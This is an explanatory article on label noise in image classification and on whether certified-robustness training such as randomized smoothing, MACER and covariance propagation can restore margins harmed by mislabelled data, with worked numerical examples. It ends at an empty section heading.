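# Certified robustness as a defence against mislabelled training data

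## What are label noise, margins and certified classifiers?

An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from a training set of images that people have labelled. Training adjusts the network until its outputs agree with those labels. This method has two well-known weaknesses. Large training sets contain wrong labels, and a big network can fit these along with the right ones. An attacker can also make the network switch to another class by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice.

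Certified robustness is a defence against attackers who alter a classifier's inputs. A classifier is certified if one can prove that no alteration below a stated size changes its prediction. In *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh (2021) suggested that training for such proofs also helps against wrong labels, because correct labels should give a network smoother margins than wrong labels.

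"Noise" means different things in these two fields. Label noise means wrong class labels in the training set. Gaussian noise means random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, added to the pixels of an image, whether or not its label is correct.

### Label noise

CIFAR-10, a standard research data set, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with 5,000 training images in each. Researchers treat the published labels as correct. To study label noise, they replace a known share of the training labels with wrong ones, train a classifier on the result, and measure its accuracy on the test images, whose labels they leave unchanged.

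A transition matrix specifies the replacement. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of true class i carries the label j. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, wrote out two such matrices for n classes and a noise rate ε:

- Under symmetric noise, an image keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε, and each of the other n − 1 classes replaces it with probability ε/(n − 1).
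- Under pair flipping, an image keeps its true label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise gets the label of the next class in the list. The last class wraps round to the first.

On CIFAR-10, symmetric noise at a rate of 50% leaves 2,500 of the 5,000 airplanes correctly labelled and spreads the rest over the nine other classes, about 278 to each. The correct label is therefore nine times as common as any single wrong one. Pair flipping at 45% leaves 2,750 airplanes correctly labelled and labels the other 2,250 "automobile". Fewer labels are wrong, but the training set holds almost as much evidence for calling an airplane an automobile as for calling it an airplane, so Han and colleagues describe pair flipping as much the harder case. When the pair-flipping rate exceeds 50%, the wrong label is more common than the right one, and no method can recover the true classes without a further assumption.

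Han and colleagues meant pair flipping to imitate annotators who confuse only very similar classes. It does this only loosely on CIFAR-10, because it changes a label to the next class in an alphabetical list, so birds are mislabelled as cats and horses as ships.

Papers do not all define the noise rate in the same way. Li and Zhu (2024), in *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, point out that some researchers draw the replacement label from all classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a tenth of the replacements then match the true label, so a nominal noise rate of 50% means that 45% of the labels are wrong.

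To study human labelling errors, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid crowdsourcing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. A single worker's label was wrong for 17 to 18% of the images. Taking a majority vote among the three lowered the error rate to 9.03%, while choosing a wrong label whenever any of the three had given one raised it to 40.21%. The workers confused trucks and automobiles far more often than other classes, and they mistook animals mostly for other animals. Their errors varied with the individual image as well as its class, which a transition matrix with fixed entries cannot reproduce.

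Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One photograph of a suspension bridge was labelled "pier", and one of a sidewinder was labelled as a Saharan horned viper, a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from it. In 3.8% of the images, the annotators found no object from any of the thousand classes. They did not audit the training images, whose error rate may differ. For whole data sets, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite older estimates from 8.0% to 38.5%. The highest is for Clothing1M, a collection of a million shop photographs whose labels come from keywords in the surrounding text.

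### Input margin and logit margin

A network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers use the word "margin" for two quantities with different units that they can compute from such a network.

The input margin of an image x is the distance from x to the nearest point that the network assigns to another class. Formally, it is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the prediction at x + δ differs from the prediction at x. Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

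The logit margin of a class is its score minus the highest score of any other class. The class must be specified because the margin's sign depends on it. The margin is never negative for the predicted class, but it is negative for the true class whenever the network errs. For a training image with a wrong label, if the margin of either the given label or the true class is positive, the other is negative.

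An image's logit margin and input margin can differ. Suppose an image has two pixels, with values x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. A linear classifier always gives class B a score of 0 and gives class A a score of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. Class A then scores 20, so the logit margin is 20. Because the classifier is linear, the distance from the image to the decision boundary is this score divided by 5, the length of the weight vector (3, 4). The input margin is therefore 4.

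Doubling every number in the rule for A raises the logit margin to 40 and the length of the weight vector to 10, but the boundary does not move, so the input margin stays at 4. The input margin can also change while the logit margin stays the same. If A scores 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ + 7.5, the logit margin is again 20, but the input margin is 8. Readers can therefore learn little from a report that some training method "increased the margin" unless they know which margin was measured and, for logits, whether it was corrected for scale.

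Logit margins are popular because computing them only requires running the network once, whereas nobody has an efficient way to compute the exact input margin of a deep network. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the logit margin could substitute for the input margin. They estimated input margins by searching for the closest image that changes the prediction, which gives an upper bound, and compared how the two margins ranked test images. The rankings agreed well in most of the networks, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. The two exceptions came from work on enlarging margins directly. All the networks had been trained for robustness, so the result is weak evidence that logit margins can be trusted in ordinary networks, especially ones that have fitted wrong labels.

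### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the input margin, so the true margin may be larger but cannot be smaller. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found a way to obtain this bound without analysing the inside of the network.

They start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and define a second one, the smoothed classifier g. For an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ perturbs every pixel value of x independently. In practice one runs the following procedure:

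1. Make 100 copies of the image, add fresh Gaussian noise to each, classify them all with f, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many f assigns to the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that f returns the candidate. Cohen and colleagues set the permitted chance of error to 0.1%.
4. If p exceeds 1/2, return the candidate with the certified radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

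Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. By the theorem, g returns the same class at every point less than R from x.

The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. Suppose f returns the candidate class for a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker then shifts x by a distance d. Among all classifiers with that share p, the one that loses the most votes under the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the shift. In this worst case, the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The candidate keeps its majority if this is above 1/2, which means d < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

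With σ = 0.5 the formula gives these radii:

| Share of votes p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |

In the row for p = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 leaves the candidate with at least 61% of the votes. A shift of 0.7 is outside the guarantee, because it could reduce that share to 45%. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to full brightness, or a thousand of them by about 3% of the range each.

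The formula above is the two-class form, which treats all rival classes as one. The general theorem also uses the runner-up's probability q and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that the two-class radius never exceeds the general one and that the two-class form gives no positive radius when p is 1/2 or less. If the leading class has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%, the two-class procedure abstains, while the general formula at σ = 0.5 would give a radius of about 0.18.

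### Why the base classifier trains on noisy images

The theorem holds for any base classifier, however it was trained, but the radii are large only if f can recognise images under heavy Gaussian noise. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and at σ = 0.5 a noisy copy typically lies about 28 units from the original, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Cohen and colleagues note that images with this much noise have practically no overlap with natural ones. A network trained only on clean images is therefore unlikely to classify them well, and its votes will be spread across several classes.

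The remedy is Gaussian augmentation, which adds fresh Gaussian noise with the same σ to an image's pixels each time the image is used in training and leaves its label unchanged. This does not affect label noise, because an airplane labelled "automobile" becomes a series of different noisy airplanes, all labelled "automobile".

A larger σ allows larger radii but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were 67% accurate at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Training that aims for larger provable bounds is called certified training, and Gaussian augmentation is its simplest form.

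### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose the base classifier f assigns 99% of the noisy copies of an airplane image to "automobile". At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier then returns "automobile" for every image within 1.16 of the original. The certificate is valid even though the answer is wrong, because the theorem guarantees only that the prediction is constant within that radius, whatever the true class is. If most airplanes in the training set were labelled "automobile", a base classifier that fit the training data well would routinely produce this result.

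The guarantee also covers only changes to the test image. If someone corrects or corrupts a single training label and retrains the network, the new base classifier has a different probability p, and the old certificate does not apply to it. Guarantees against changed training labels exist, but they need a separate construction.

### The average certified radius

A wrong answer can have a large radius, so a fair summary of a classifier must use the true labels. In *MACER*, a paper on certified training, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) define the radius as zero for any image that the classifier gets wrong. The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of these radii over a test set. Suppose a classifier gets two of four test images right, with radii of 0.64 and 0.26, abstains on the third and misclassifies the fourth with a radius of 1.16. The last two count as zero, so the ACR is 0.90/4,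 or about 0.23.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this metric, partly because it gives disproportionate weight to progress on easy images. The radius climbs steeply as p approaches 1, so raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 on a hard image adds nothing.

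They also prove that a classifier which returns the same class for every image can reach any ACR, given enough noisy copies to count. With the usual 100,000 copies, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. A classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so its ACR at that σ is 0.19. This is about a third of the 0.56 that Sun and colleagues report for a real network with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ.

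The ACR is thus a classifier's accuracy multiplied by the mean certified radius of its correct predictions. A network with 80% accuracy and a mean radius of 0.5 has an ACR of 0.40, and so does one with 50% accuracy and a mean radius of 0.8. After training on wrong labels, a higher ACR could come from better accuracy, larger margins, or a gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other.

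## Do wrong labels shrink or distort a network's margins?

Wrong labels can reduce a network's margins in two ways, depending on whether the network memorises them. Memorisation means fitting a training image's label even when the rest of the data contradicts it. Without memorisation, wrong labels still lower the probability the network assigns to the true class, which reduces its logit margins but need not move its decision boundaries. If the network memorises a wrong label, it predicts the wrong class for that image, so correctly labelled images nearby lie close to a decision boundary and have small input margins.

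### Without memorisation, logit margins shrink but boundaries can stay put

The difference between two of a network's logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities it gives to those two classes. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the training label. For each kind of image, the average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the training labels.

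Under pair flipping at 45%, an ideal predictor that achieves this gives a clear image of an airplane a probability of 0.55 for "airplane" and 0.45 for "automobile", so its logit margin is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With clean labels, the probability of "airplane" would approach 1 and the logit margin would grow without limit. The predictor returns "airplane" in both cases. If every image shows its class this clearly, the predictor makes the same decisions as one trained on clean labels, and its input margins are also the same.

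The type of label noise affects the logit margin more than the rate does, as these values for ten classes show:

| Label noise | True class | Strongest rival | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair flipping, 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| Pair flipping, 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Pair flipping, 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 0.60 | 0.044 | 2.60 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 0.20 | 0.089 | 0.81 |

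Small logit margins matter because real training sets are finite. Suppose 20 airplane images look so alike that the network treats them as one image. Under pair flipping at 45%, "automobile" labels outnumber "airplane" labels in about a quarter of such groups, and a network that predicts each group's majority label gets those groups wrong. Under symmetric noise at 40%, a wrong class has at least as many labels as the right one in fewer than one group in a thousand.

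Pair flipping also moves the ideal boundary wherever images are ambiguous. Take a blurred image that has an 80% chance of showing an airplane and a 20% chance of showing an automobile. After pair flipping at 45%, its label is "airplane" with probability 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and "automobile" with probability 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.47, so the ideal predictor now returns "automobile". It returns "airplane" only for images with at least an 85% chance of showing an airplane, which means the boundary has moved towards the clear airplanes. Symmetric noise at rates below 90% doesn't move the boundary, because it keeps the classes in the same order of probability.

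### A memorised label puts a boundary nearby

Suppose a network classifies an airplane image x correctly but has memorised the wrong label "automobile" for another airplane image z, at distance r from x. Because the predictions at x and z differ, the input margins of both images are by definition at most r. This holds whatever the classifier's architecture or training method.

This is only an upper bound, and it may be loose. A classifier could be right everywhere except in tiny regions around the mislabelled training images, whose wrong labels it has memorised. It would have almost perfect accuracy, and only inputs close to one of these regions would have small margins. The damage would then depend on how much of the data lies close to those images.

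Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found conditions under which nearly all of it does. Their theorem concerns the adversarial error, which is the share of new inputs that a classifier either gets wrong or would get wrong after some change of at most a given size. They state it for two classes, with these conditions:

- A set of k balls of radius ρ together holds at least a share c₁ of the data, and each ball holds at least c₂/k.
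- Each ball contains inputs of only one true class.
- Chance flips each training label independently, with probability η.
- The classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones.
- There are at least (k/(ηc₂)) ln(k/δ) training examples.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial error for changes of size up to 2ρ is at least c₁.

Each training example has probability at least ηc₂/k of landing in a given ball and getting a wrong label. With the stated number of examples, the chance that a given ball contains no mislabelled example is at most δ/k, so all k balls contain one with probability at least 1 − δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so every input in the balls is then within 2ρ of a memorised wrong label.

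For example, suppose 100 balls each hold 1% of the data and 10% of the labels are wrong. About 7,600 training examples are then enough for 95% confidence that every new input is either misclassified or has an input margin of at most 2ρ. If only 1% of the labels are wrong, about 76,000 examples are enough. Given enough data, the effect still occurs at lower noise rates, as long as the classifier fits every label.

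### Real networks are more vulnerable than the theorems require

Real images may not form balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, point out that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are not much further apart than images of the same class. They proved a stronger law without this assumption. Take any bounded region that holds a share μ of the data, and let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover it. If a classifier fits every label in a training set of at least (8N/(μη)) ln(2N/δ) examples, then with probability 1 − δ its adversarial error for changes of size ρ is at least μ/4. The proof loses one factor of a half by considering only the more common class in the region, and another by discarding balls with too little data to guarantee that they contain a wrong label.

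The weakness of this law is that it requires a very large number of examples, N. MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, has images of only 784 pixels. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that covering the whole space of such images would raise the required number of examples to about 10⁷⁸⁴. Experiments, however, show the effect with 50,000 examples.

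A better proof cannot close this gap either without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal consider data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with 1.01^d training examples. The classifier with pinpricks described above can fit every label, right or wrong, and still have an adversarial error close to zero when d is large, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere lie far apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, for which 1.01^d is about 19 trillion.

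Real networks are vulnerable with far fewer examples, so they presumably do not fit wrong labels by changing their predictions only in tiny regions around the mislabelled points. Paleka and Sanyal illustrated this with 50 points in three dimensions, where the class depended on the first coordinate and the third hardly varied. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained a small network until it fitted them all. Within the plane of the first two coordinates, only the areas around mislabelled points were vulnerable. But a step of less than 0.04 along the third coordinate could change the predicted class of nearly every point in the plane. In fitting a few wrong labels, the network had shrunk its margins almost everywhere along the third coordinate, where the data did little to constrain its predictions.

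Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved something similar for linear regression. Their model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. It has more weights than training examples, and it uses the shortest weight vector that fits every example exactly, including the noise in the labels. Under known conditions on the data, the model's ordinary error on new inputs still falls to zero as the training set grows. Hao and Zhang showed that its adversarial error grows without limit unless the noise is very weak.

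An input change of length α can alter the prediction by up to α times the length of the weight vector. To fit the noise, the model puts weight on many features that vary little among natural inputs. These weights barely affect ordinary predictions, but an attacker can shift all of those features at once. Without label noise, the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it cannot be longer, and the model stays robust. Hao and Zhang proved that, under a further condition on the data, penalising long weight vectors, as ridge regression does, cannot keep the errors on ordinary and attacked inputs both small, whatever the strength of the penalty. They extended the main result to two-layer networks in a regime where training is almost linear. Their models predict numbers and are scored by squared error, so they have no class boundary or margin in the sense used here, but the vulnerability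 has the same source.

### The law of robustness

Another result concerns how many parameters a smooth fit requires. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the greatest rate at which its output changes with distance in its input, so a smooth function has a small one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered n training examples in d dimensions with noisy labels. If a function with p parameters fits these labels more closely than the noise level, and so fits some of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of √(nd/p) for a broad class of data distributions.

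Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but a network with only that many has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. Keeping the constant at a fixed size takes about nd parameters, d times as many. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √d is about 55 and nd is about 154 million. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the law leaves out constants and natural images vary in fewer independent directions than they have pixels.

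The law applies only to functions that fit the noise, so a network that does not fit the wrong labels can be smooth with far fewer parameters. Having nd parameters is also necessary but not sufficient under the law, because a smooth fit may exist that training does not find. Hao and Zhang present their result as a counterexample to the hope that extra parameters make a noisy fit robust, since their linear model keeps getting steeper even though it has more parameters than examples.

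### Human mistakes do less harm than random ones

All these theorems assume that wrong labels fall at random. Paleka and Sanyal proved that an attacker who chooses which labels to corrupt has only a small advantage over random flips. Random flips produce at least half as much adversarial error as the best choice of corrupted examples, if the test-time changes are allowed to be twice as large and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

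Wrong labels do much less harm if they fall on unusual images. Suppose half of the data belongs to a few large groups of similar images and the other half to a great many small groups. Random flips put wrong labels in every large group, which endangers at least half of the data. If the same number of wrong labels falls only on the small groups, each one endangers a tiny share of the data, and a classifier can fit them all while staying robust almost everywhere.

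Human mistakes seem to follow this second pattern. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on the crowdsourced CIFAR-10 labels of Wei and colleagues, about 9% of which are wrong, and on similar CIFAR-100 labels, about 40% of which are wrong. For comparison, they also trained networks on the original labels and on labels with random errors at the same rates. All the networks fitted their training labels. On both data sets, the networks trained with random errors were more vulnerable to attack than those trained with human errors. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

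They also computed a memorisation score for each image, which measures how much worse a network does on the image when trained without it. Images that the annotators had mislabelled scored higher than average, so these images tend to be unlike the rest of their class. A network that memorises such labels loses little margin on typical images. Experiments with random label noise therefore probably overstate how much ordinary annotation errors shrink margins.

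### Measured input margins of training images

In *The Missing Margin* (2023), Theunissen, Mouton and Davel measured how wrong labels affect the margins of individual training images. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of the training images in MNIST and 10% in CIFAR-10. On MNIST they trained networks with a single hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units, and on CIFAR-10 they trained networks with four convolutional layers of varying width. They continued training until almost no training errors remained, so the networks had memorised nearly all the wrong labels.

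For each network, they picked 10,000 training images at random and kept those that the network classified according to their given labels. For each image, they then searched for the closest point on the boundary with each of the other nine classes and took the shortest of the nine distances as the input margin. Like the search by Ngnawé and colleagues, this gives an upper bound on the true margin.

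Mislabelled images had smaller margins, on average, than correctly labelled images in the same network. The correctly labelled images' average margin was itself well below that of images in a network trained entirely on clean labels. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, adds that this gap was present at every network size. Larger networks had larger margins for both kinds of image and made fewer errors on held-out images.

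On MNIST, the networks with wrong labels trained for 1,000 passes through the data and the others for only 100, so the two groups are not quite comparable. On CIFAR-10, all the networks trained for 500 passes, and the gap also appeared.

In a second experiment, Theunissen and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the same share of images with random pixels. The networks had to memorise these examples too, since random pixels contain no trace of a digit or an animal. Yet the margins of the remaining images were close to those in networks trained on clean data, especially when the network was large. Memorisation therefore shrinks the margins of correctly labelled images mainly when the memorised labels contradict those of similar images.

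Theunissen and colleagues attribute the small margins to nearby images with different labels, in line with the upper bound r. They computed each image's distance to the closest training image with a different label, before and after adding the wrong labels. On MNIST, this distance fell sharply for many images, and those with the smallest margins tended to lie close to an image with a conflicting label. On CIFAR-10, the distance fell sharply for relatively few images, and small margins were less clearly linked to proximity, although the average margin of correctly labelled images also shrank. The upper bound therefore explains the MNIST result better than the CIFAR-10 result. On CIFAR-10, the margins may have shrunk in directions that do not lead to any training image, as in Paleka and Sanyal's three-dimensional example.

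### Attacks on test images

Theunissen and colleagues measured margins only for training images, whereas certified radii are normally reported for test images. Sanyal and colleagues used test images, but measured adversarial error rather than distances. They first built a very simple task from two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, in which every example was a copy of one of the two with Gaussian noise added. They flipped some of the 4,000 training labels, trained a network with four fully connected layers until it fitted all the labels it could, and searched for adversarial changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range per pixel.

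With little Gaussian noise, the copies of each digit were too similar for the network to tell the mislabelled ones from the rest, so it could not memorise the wrong labels. Both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With more Gaussian noise it could memorise them, and the adversarial error rose much faster than the test error. At the highest noise level, over a range of flip rates, the network still classified nearly all unaltered test examples correctly, but its adversarial error had already jumped.

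The timing is also evidence that memorisation contributes to adversarial vulnerability. At iteration 20, the network had learned the two classes but had not yet fitted the wrong labels. By iteration 160 it had fitted all the wrong labels, and attacks found far more adversarial examples. Most of these later adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that stopping training early may protect a network partly because it prevents memorisation.

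On the full MNIST data, they again found that adversarial error rose much more steeply with label noise than ordinary test error did. These results fit the view that memorised labels shrink the input margins of test images. But adversarial error also counts images the network gets wrong without any attack, so it mixes accuracy with margin, as the average certified radius does. The rise in ordinary error was too small to explain the whole effect on MNIST, but it could matter a good deal on harder data with more label noise.

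### Logit margins and decision regions

Logit margins can fail to show any effect of wrong labels. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with entirely random labels, most of which were wrong. The distribution of the training images' logit margins, computed for their given labels, looked similar in both cases.

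Margins were clearly smaller with random labels once Bartlett and colleagues divided them by the network's spectral complexity. They calculated this quantity by multiplying together the greatest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, then applying a correction. The product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so the division corrects the logit margins for scale. *Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) also reports smaller margins for randomised than for natural labels, across all the training points of two convolutional networks.

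A normalised logit margin is still not an input margin, because the product of stretching factors can greatly exceed the true steepness around an image. Small normalised margins also do not show that labels are wrong. Bartlett and colleagues found that CIFAR-100 with its true labels had margins about as small as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Their measure reflects how hard the labels are to fit, which can have causes other than wrong labels. To test wrong labels, both studies randomised every label, which left no correct majority for the network to learn from. Neither therefore shows what happens to correctly labelled images when a minority of labels is wrong.

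Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, studied the shape of the decision regions. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, at widths from 1 to 64. They picked three correctly labelled training images at a time and plotted the predicted class across the plane through them. At a width of about 10, where the network could only just fit all the training labels, the plane broke up into many small regions of different classes, and test error peaked. The regions were smooth both in narrower networks, which could not memorise the wrong labels, and in the widest networks, which had memorised them.

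This fragmentation is the clearest case of wrong labels distorting boundaries, but smooth regions in such a plot do not imply large margins. The plane contains only two of the 3,072 directions in which an image can change, and the shortest path to a boundary usually lies outside it. A wide network can therefore look smooth between three images and still have smaller input margins than it would with clean labels, as Theunissen and colleagues found for their own wide networks.

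None of these experiments used pair flipping. At a rate of 45%, pair flipping gives the label "automobile" to nearly half of the airplanes most similar to a given airplane, whereas only a tenth would have any wrong label in the data Theunissen and colleagues used to train their CIFAR-10 networks. A network that memorised all of the flipped labels would probably lose more input margin than theirs did. A network that memorised none of them could have a logit margin of only 0.20 on a clear airplane and still lose no input margin.

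## How is certified training supposed to restore the margins?

In *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances*, Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh add the certified radius to the training loss, so that the network learns both to match the training labels and to keep its decision boundaries away from the training images. They mainly aimed to make certified training faster, and they present label noise as a further use. Other methods for noisy labels estimate the transition matrix or compare several networks to pick out the labels that are probably correct. Zhen and colleagues wanted to know whether a single network trained to be robust could handle noisy labels without either technique.

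### The hypothesis

Zhen and colleagues hypothesise that clean labels give a smoother margin than noisy ones, and they illustrate this with a figure of two lines. They write that the margin will resemble the red line after ordinary training on noisy labels and the green line if the network is robust. They do not name a data set, network or measurement behind the lines, so the figure appears to be a sketch of the expected effect.

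Zhen and colleagues seem to use "margin" to mean the shape of the decision boundary rather than the input margin or the logit margin, since they later write of smoothing "the margin of the decision boundary". A network that memorises wrong labels has to bend its boundary around the mislabelled images, and a robust network would presumably have a simpler one. Zhen and colleagues do not define smoothness or say how to measure it.

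The network's prediction is constant within the certified radius of each image, so if two images at distance r get different predictions, their radii add up to at most r. If training requires a radius of at least 1 around every training image, the network cannot fit conflicting labels on two images less than 2 apart. It can fit only one of the two labels, presumably the one that more similar images share.

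This constraint is weak for photographs. Two CIFAR-10 images that differ by only 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values are 5.5 apart, so a network can usually fit both labels and still give each image a radius of 1 or 2. Geometry alone therefore does not guarantee that training for large radii prevents memorisation on such data. If it does prevent it, it must do so by changing which patterns the network learns most easily.

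### MACER: a radius that training can enlarge

The method builds on MACER, the certified training of Zhai and colleagues. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues finds a radius by counting votes, and training cannot use a count. Training changes the weights in tiny steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, but a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every vote as it was. MACER therefore replaces the votes with probabilities:

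1. Make k noisy copies of a training image. Zhai and colleagues used 16 copies on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.
2. Convert the logits for each copy into class probabilities and average them over the copies. A copy that looks only slightly more like an airplane than an automobile might add 0.51 to the airplane total, where a hard vote would add 1.
3. Put the averages for the given label and its strongest rival into the general radius formula, in place of the shares of votes.
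4. Add a penalty if the resulting radius is below a target.

In step 2, Zhai and colleagues multiply the logits by 16 before they compute the radius, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 and brings the result close to a real vote. The loss for one image is

cross-entropy + λ · max(0, target − radius),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In their experiments the target is 4σ, or 2.0 at σ = 0.5. The penalty stops at the target because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 1 that a few confident images would otherwise produce enormous changes to the weights.

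MACER applies the penalty only to images whose given label has the highest average probability, a condition that matters a great deal for label noise. For all other images, it uses the cross-entropy alone.

The noisy copies slow training. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues report 504 seconds per pass through the data, against 31 seconds for plain Gaussian augmentation. The ACR rose by a third, from 0.416 to 0.556. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), which tests attacks on certified networks, summarises MACER less favourably, as a gain of 10 to 20% for more than ten times the computation in training.

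### Propagating the noise without sampling

Zhen and colleagues dispense with the noisy copies. Gaussian noise turns an image into a cloud of possible inputs, and two quantities describe such a cloud completely. The mean μ is its centre, and the covariance matrix Σ lists how much each value varies and how each pair of values varies together. At the input, the mean is the image itself, and every value has variance σ² independently of the others. The method then updates both quantities at each layer:

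| Layer | New mean | New covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with weights W and offset b | Wᵀμ + b | WᵀΣW |
| Convolution | the usual convolution of μ | (1 + r)WᵀΣW |
| Average pooling over k × k positions | the average of the means | Σ/k² |
| ReLU, which sets negative values to zero | the exact mean of a Gaussian value after this step | Σ, unchanged |

Neighbouring positions in an image share inputs after the first layer, so their perturbations are correlated. The first convolution of the ImageNet network outputs 802,816 values, which form more than 300 billion pairs, too many for all their correlations to be calculated. Zhen and colleagues instead keep one covariance matrix for all positions, of size 64 × 64 in this layer, and treat different positions as independent. To compensate, they multiply the covariance by 1 + r, where r is an assumed upper limit on the correlation between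 two positions. They tried values of r from 0 to 0.4 on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and got the highest ACR at 0.2.

They also changed the network to suit the method. They replaced max pooling with average pooling because the largest of several Gaussian values is not Gaussian. They left out batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, because it can greatly amplify a perturbation.

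### The radius formula

At the last layer, the method has a mean and a covariance matrix for the logits. Let a be the class with the highest mean logit and b the runner-up. If the logits are Gaussian, so is the gap between them. Its mean is m = μₐ − μ_b, and its variance is s² = Σₐₐ + Σ_bb − 2Σₐ_b. Class a therefore beats class b on a noisy copy with probability p = Φ(m/s). Putting p and 1 − p into the general radius formula gives

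R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p)) = σΦ⁻¹(p) = σm/s.

The estimated radius is thus σ times the mean logit gap, divided by the standard deviation of that gap.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the logits for "airplane" and "automobile" have means of 6 and 3, variances of 3 and 2, and a covariance of 0.5. The gap between them has mean 3 and variance 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. "Airplane" has the higher logit on 93% of the noisy copies, and the radius is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. Training can enlarge the radius by widening the gap or making it less sensitive to noise.

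Doubling all the logits doubles both m and s, so the radius does not change, unlike a raw logit margin. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact input margin. In the earlier two-pixel example, the logit gap was 20 and the weight vector had length 5, so the standard deviation of the gap is 5σ and R = σ × 20/(5σ) = 4, as before.

For a deep network, R is only an estimate. A certificate requires a lower bound on the share of copies for which class a scores highest. The formula instead uses the probability that a scores higher than b, which can be larger because a third class may score highest on some copies. Zhen and colleagues therefore use the formula only in training, and measure the radii they report with the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

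### How the approximations behave in deep networks

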